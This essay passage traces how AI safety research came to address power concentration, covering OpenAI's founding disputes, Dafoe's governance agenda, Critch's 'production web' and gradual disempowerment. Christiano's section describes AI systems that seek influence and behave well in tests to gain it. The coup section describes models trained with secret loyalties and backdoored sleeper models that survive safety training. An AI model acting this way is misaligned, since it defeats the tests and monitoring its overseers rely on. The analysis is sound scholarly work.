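By 2026 Ngo's criticism was harsher. In *What just happened?* he described an "unwillingness to directly challenge power structures", which he saw above all in how little the community had criticised AI companies until recently. He blamed a fear of criticising powerful people in public and a habit of assuming that everyone meant well. He had shared that fear. When the researcher Adam Shimi raised the subject on LessWrong, Ngo strongly downvoted the post, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also looked for any public criticism Paul Christiano had made of OpenAI while working there, and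 found none.

Ngo's account helps explain why safety researchers wrote so little about the power of the companies that employed them or gave them access to models. It cannot explain the original agenda, because Yudkowsky published his plan for Friendly AI 14 years before OpenAI was founded.

Wei Dai thought Ngo was too kind to the first generation. Replying to an earlier post in the same series, Dai recalled that around 2013 Yudkowsky's institute intended to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai had criticised that plan when most of LessWrong supported it. He thought the errors were there from the start, because people in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy. Ngo answered that this was close to an argument for doubting everything. He also thought the institute's plan was the kind that fails harmlessly, since it called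 for understanding agents in theory before building one.

Another commenter doubted that anyone had clearly made a mistake. Ngo had mainly complained that alignment researchers had done more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. The commenter replied that making AI powerful was much easier, and that publicity about superintelligence was bound to make some people race to build it.

Dai's argument traces the problem to the field's founding, but it gives little support to the claim that AI safety neglected power concentration because of who founded it. If everyone is bad at strategy, diplomats or trade unionists would have made serious mistakes too, and Dai gives no reason to expect mathematicians and philosophers to neglect power in particular. His example is more useful. The institute's plan would have put the first superintelligence in the hands of a few people, and its supporters seem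 to have worried far more about whether the machine would work than about that concentration of power.

### Why the methods changed faster than the danger

None of these channels inherently favours misalignment. If the founders had written mainly about dictators with robot armies, university groups could have handed out books about that, and donors could have funded prizes for ideas on how to stop a coup. The channels can therefore explain why an early priority lasted, but not why the founders chose it.

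Copying has limits even as an explanation of why the founders' ranking lasted. Suppose each group of recruits trains the next, and 90% of them adopt their teachers' ranking while the other 10% work one out for themselves. After ten rounds, only about 35% would hold the original ranking through an unbroken chain of teachers. For misalignment to stay on top, either the copying must have been more faithful than that, or many of the people who thought it through must have reached the founders' conclusion independently.

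The field did change in other ways. Early researchers mostly argued from first principles and proved theorems about ideal agents. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Within those six years, the emphasis moved from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models.

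Researchers can find out quite quickly whether a new method works, but no experiment can show in the same way that tyranny is a worse danger than misalignment, so a mistaken ranking of the two could last for decades. In one test of a method that Ngo describes, OpenAI trained a small language model on people's judgements of its answers. People preferred its answers to those of a model with more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

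The new methods also kept researchers' attention on the model. According to *Whose Safety?*, almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Someone who knows how to attack a language model can learn to examine its internals without leaving computer science. Studying how a company's leaders might take over a government would require evidence about people and institutions, which hardly anyone in the field was collecting. However, these papers are poor evidence that their authors feared a machine takeover, because *Whose Safety?* found that catastrophic risks of any kind were almost absent from them.

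Companies had a commercial reason to support some of the new methods. Training on people's judgements, for example, made language models follow instructions better, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Research on the dangers of a company's own power has no such commercial use. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. They would presumably have avoided studying how OpenAI's leaders could misuse its models.

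That pressure would have affected employees no matter who had founded the field. It affected independent institutes less, and their donors could have funded work on power concentration at any time. Yet by late 2025 those donors had publicly funded very little of it. People in that part of the field more likely inherited the founders' priorities or still agreed with their reasons.

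## The growth of work on power and structural risk

Work on power grew after 2014, and looking at who did it is one way to test the founder explanation. If most of it came from people already in the field who had revised their premises about AI, then those premises explain more of the early neglect than the field's membership does. The reverse is true if most of it came from newcomers with other training.

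### Who would control OpenAI

Who would own a superintelligence became a practical question once people started companies to build one. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces this message and others from a later lawsuit. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his 2016 complaint about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

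Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit at the end of 2015. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they began to negotiate over a company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk proposed a board on which the first investors, mainly himself, would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would reduce his share of the votes to 25%. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's appointees could have rejected every candidate and kept their four-to-three majority.

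On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, told Musk that this structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

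Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had nearly agreed to Musk's terms. They had not thought seriously about what success would mean because it seemed hubristic, and the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had distracted them from the question of control. These reasons for neglecting power have little to do with libertarian politics or the theory of rational agents, and they could affect anyone who starts a company. OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, so the selection may be unfair to him, but this admission reflects badly on OpenAI's own founders.

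The dispute did not lead them to rank the risk of a dictator above the risk of misaligned AI. In January 2018, Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

OpenAI's charter, from later that year, covers both dangers. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but did not define "unduly" or name anyone outside the company to judge. Its promise on safety was more specific. If another careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. That might prevent a reckless race, but it would also leave the leading project with one fewer rival, which could concentrate power. OpenAI did not specify in the charter which promise takes priority.

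Eight years later, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed resisting concentrated power first among five principles for OpenAI. He wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI alone. A chief executive has obvious reasons to write this, so it is better evidence that the subject had become prominent than that the company would give up any power.

### A political scientist's agenda

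*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research programme on how humanity could manage the arrival of advanced AI. It listed four possible sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they value to keep up. The last resembles Bostrom's argument about hobbyists who lose out to single-minded competitors. Totalitarianism came first in the list, but Dafoe said he was not advising researchers on which topic to put first. He did include it alongside misalignment and give it its own research questions.

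Dafoe explained how AI could change a country's form of government. People's searches, messages and movements might soon reveal enough about their intentions for a state to find its opponents before they organise. Better lie detection and persuasion would help it break up the groups that remained. Autonomous weapons would let a dictator use force without the consent of officers and soldiers. Mumford had made a similar point about human parts that could disobey, but Dafoe asked researchers to map these trends and propose safeguards.

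He also looked for ways AI might help citizens. A voter could promise to support a third party only if 40% of the electorate did the same, and software could find out whether enough people agreed. Cryptography might let police search for evidence of crime without reading everyone's messages. But Dafoe suspected that a really useful personal adviser would require something close to AGI, and so arrive late. Surveillance and autonomous weapons need much less advanced AI, so rulers might get their most useful tools years before citizens get theirs.

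In the agenda, Dafoe considered questions about domestic politics generally less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years. A slow change in the balance between citizens and the state matters less if a superintelligence will soon upset that balance anyway. Dafoe is a political scientist, and he still accepted a short forecast as a reason to spend less time on politics. This supports the explanation that the founders' priorities came from their forecasts.

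Zwetsloot and Dafoe then argued that existing incentives can cause what looks like a technical accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

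AI can also change the incentives. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has a stronger reason to break into its rivals' computer networks before a crisis begins. Neither this example nor the car crash requires a superintelligence or a sudden takeoff. Once people used AI in cars and armies, researchers could study structural risk without first deciding whether the founders' forecast was right.

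### Slower ways to lose control

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known account of a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. The account has two parts, both of which rely on how engineers train AI.

The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep those that work, but trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice. Christiano expected AI to make the first kind of task far easier than the second, and society to gradually shift towards pursuing whatever it could measure. Companies would report rising profits, and increasingly earn them by manipulating customers and regulators. Their shareholders would try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would only make them believe they were succeeding. Even the owners would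 lose control in this scenario, which makes it nearly the opposite of power concentration.

In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Testing for good behaviour may not expose such a system, since behaving well in tests also helps it gain influence. These systems could be useful for years. Then so many might fail together during a war or a serious cyberattack that people could not recover, or military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing obeys it.

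Christiano thought a fast enough takeoff would look more like the older picture, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory before the world had widely adopted AI. He called these the most important problems if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) attributed the risk to competition between AI systems rather than to the systems themselves. In his main story, companies buy software that advises managers and soon replaces them, and firms that hesitate fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from human workers or banks. Consumers get very cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms too heavily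 to shut them down. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with governments that demand detailed reports from the firms. In that version, some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others do the same or fall behind. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He called this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. Correcting one company would therefore achieve little unless something also reduced the pressure on the rest.

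Competition may not be the only cause of the disaster in Critch's story. If each firm's software served its shareholders faithfully, it would presumably stop producing before they ran out of air. Critch wrote that the firms' real objectives were opaque products of their training, which suggests that every firm has a misaligned system and that aligning each of them might prevent the disaster. He thought that better systems and gentler competition were both valuable and arguably necessary.

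*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats his process as essentially the same idea as structural risk. It also warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. For example, one reader could classify the production web as misalignment and another as structural risk.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues applied a similar argument to the main institutions of society, beginning with the economy. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers live on wages, so people influence what companies do both by working and by spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages make up a smaller part of all income, and companies have more reason to produce what other companies and states want for their machines. Managers also hand over decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for human judgement is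 slower than one that doesn't.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If a government collects 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike that stops half of all work cuts its income by 40%, and it has to negotiate. If wages later supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike cuts its income by 5%. Machines can also do the jobs of the officials and police who might have sided with the strikers. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises the result as a state that governs effectively but offers people no real part in governing.

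The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, people have had to create stories, beliefs and customs and pass them on, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to disappear with them. AI can create and spread culture without people, which removes this limit, and competition for attention may favour material that exploits human weaknesses. People might then want things that serve whoever, or whatever, is shaping the culture, and would be less likely to use their remaining votes and money to resist.

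Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People with less income have less influence over the state, and a state that needs them less has less reason to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare people's say in decisions in the most extreme case to that of cattle on an industrial farm. This could happen without anyone planning it or any group of human rulers benefiting from it.

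The weakest point is the link between being useful and being looked after. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, and Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich. Pensioners have working relatives and once worked themselves, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, but the examples still suggest that laws and habits can protect people long after the economic reason for doing so has weakened. Drexler's distinction between states that serve their people and states that exploit them still seems relevant.

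### Taking power with loyal machines

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar started from the same loss of human leverage but considered what happens when somebody does plan to benefit. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each is 80% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is only about 1%. If machines replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three all agree is 51%. Real officers watch what the others do, so their choices are not independent, but a plotter who needs fewer people still risks fewer refusals and leaks.

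Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways AI could remove this protection. One is open loyalty to a head of state, as in their example of the robot soldiers. No one has to tamper with the machines if their instructions already put the leader's orders above the law.

Another is secret loyalty. A few people inside an AI company could train a system to pass every test while it works for them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, an article based largely on the report, describes such systems spreading through the economy, the government and the army and helping the people they secretly serve when they get the chance. Companies also use AI to build its successors, so a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on. Anthropic researchers had already trained language models to behave normally until they met a hidden trigger, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.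 They were studying deceptive AI rather than coups, so some of the best evidence that secret loyalties are technically possible came from research on misalignment.

The third way is exclusive access to the newest AI systems, which the company that builds them usually has before anyone else. If these systems are far better than the public ones at planning, hacking and weapons design, whoever controls them could set a huge number of copies to work on taking power. Courts and legislatures would have no comparable systems to advise them. The plotters might not need an army at first if their systems could gain enough money and influence from inside the company.

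These routes can combine. A company's leaders might use their exclusive access to win military contracts, then supply the army with machines secretly loyal to the leaders. A president might instead force the company to make the machines loyal to the presidency.

The remedies that 80,000 Hours lists include monitoring how companies use their own models and limiting staff access to versions that will follow any instruction. It also suggests publishing the rules a model is supposed to follow, inspecting models for hidden loyalties, and requiring several people to authorise extreme military actions. Internal monitoring might catch a rogue employee, but it would do little about a chief executive to whom the monitors report. Sharing powerful systems among several institutions would restrain the chief executive more effectively, though, as 80,000 Hours warns, wider access has its own dangers.

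### Small harms and social resistance

Some recent accounts describe routes to catastrophe other than a coup or a steady loss of influence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises the scenario in her 2025 paper, which combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, falling trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Several of these are standard subjects in AI ethics. Her argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about these subjects, and so connects literatures that Roytburg and Miller found were largely separate.

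The critique, published in 2026, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both leave out how people would respond. In these accounts, feedback almost always makes matters worse. But people act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon make workers powerless might provoke a political upheaval before AI can actually do so. The critique calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

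Workers have sometimes resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike partly over AI. People who lose work might organise against AI companies, while people whose jobs depend on those companies might form a bloc to defend them.

The critique also points to early decisions that become hard to reverse. An act of Parliament in 1846 settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks, and the choice long outlasted the arguments for it. An early law on who may command military AI might last as long, whether it was good or bad. Countries could also diverge: the European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock of automation, while the Chinese Communist Party might restrict AI to protect its own control. People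 in one country could then learn from another's mistakes, unless competition pushed every country in the same direction.

These are real omissions, but they do not show that people would keep their influence. The critique concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. A strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need. Resistance would have its best chance early, while companies and states still depended on people. It could also end badly, because riots would give a government a pretext for deploying machines that obey it without question. A gradual loss of influence might lead to a coup in this way.

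### Who did the work, and what had changed

The authors' backgrounds and premises fall into a less tidy pattern than either explanation predicts.

| Work | Authors' training and ties | Premise that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's emails and charter, 2017–2018 | Entrepreneurs and AI researchers outside the founders' institutes | A real company had to decide who would control AGI |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Political scientist at Bostrom's institute | AI could cause catastrophe before reaching human level |
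| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Political scientists with ties to the same institute | AI in use already affected competition and security |
| Christiano, 2019 | Computer scientist with early ties to Yudkowsky's institute | Slower takeoff, with AI in wide use |
| Critch, 2021 | Mathematician and former fellow of Yudkowsky's institute | Many owners and systems, whatever the speed |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly technical researchers, several from within the field | Gradual progress, with AI replacing people throughout society |
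| Forethought's report on coups, 2025 | Researchers from the effective altruism community | Real companies and armies with increasingly capable AI |
| Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Philosopher who works on both AI ethics and safety | Catastrophe without a decisive event |

Dafoe is the best evidence for the view that the field needed different people. He had studied the causes of war, and within a few years of turning to AI he produced a larger programme of research on power than the founders had in more than a decade. But he worked with the founders rather than forcing the subject on them from outside. He wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) with Bostrom, and its first version dates from 2016. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he traced his group's work to the institute's long interest in superintelligence, and above all to Bostrom's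 book. In his agenda, he thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Shulman and Tallinn, four of the seven people counted here as founders. GovAI (2018), his research centre's annual report, lists Open Philanthropy among the centre's funders.

Dafoe's training probably affected what he noticed, and the founders' circle gave him a place to work on it. They hired a political scientist deliberately, so their own interests had already begun to widen. That would be hard to explain if they had been hostile to the subject or unable to see its importance. But it took them until the mid-2010s, even though Bostrom had already described, in 2002, a small group choosing a superintelligence's goals.

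Critch's case is clearer evidence of a change of ideas, since his training stayed the same while he came to see conflict among many owners as part of the danger. Critch is a mathematician who worked at Yudkowsky's institute and helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to many people in the same community. He did have help from other fields, crediting Thomas Krendl Gilbert with interdisciplinary advice on the production web and saying he had only recently learned of a related concept in sociology. He also cited the 2013 race model and a book by Yudkowsky on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, so some of his material came from the founders.

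The report on coups is harder to explain by a slower takeoff, because its argument still allows for very rapid progress. 80,000 Hours says advanced AI might trigger explosive growth, and whoever controlled the best systems might then dominate everyone else. Bostrom could have written much the same in 2014. By 2025, however, companies with identifiable leaders were building such systems, and the systems usually followed instructions. People who had doubted that engineers could make an AI obey its owners now had more reason to worry about how the owners would use it. Current politics may have mattered too, but the argument would apply to any ambitious head of state.

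Davidson and Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper, also came from the wider community. Davidson had studied the speed of AI takeoff at Open Philanthropy. Hadshar had reviewed the evidence for misaligned, power-seeking AI only two years earlier, although she had also contributed to Dafoe's agenda in 2018. Because both were already in the field, the arrival of newcomers cannot explain why they took up power concentration.

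Gradual disempowerment is a mixed case. Kulveit had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Krueger, a co-author, had written the 2020 agenda with Critch on many people and many systems. The paper drew on economics and political theory, but most of the team had technical training. The subject has since spread through the field's usual channels, and Sahoo developed it in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) while on a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. The 2026 critique, by contrast, came from Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague who used sociology to ask about protest and conflict. A sociologist in the founders' circle might have asked the same questions much earlier.

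Insiders therefore produced most of the works on this list, usually after at least one premise had changed. This suggests that ideas mattered more than membership, but the list is biased towards insiders because most of its works became well known in AI safety. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, who would count as outsiders, also wrote about AI and concentrated power in 2021. Insiders had an audience in the field that these outsiders lacked, partly because the insiders accepted that machines might soon surpass people.

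Changes of premise also had different effects. Christiano stopped assuming a sudden takeoff and wrote about misalignment in a slower world. Dafoe, who still expected AI to become superhuman at most important tasks within the century, wrote about dictators.
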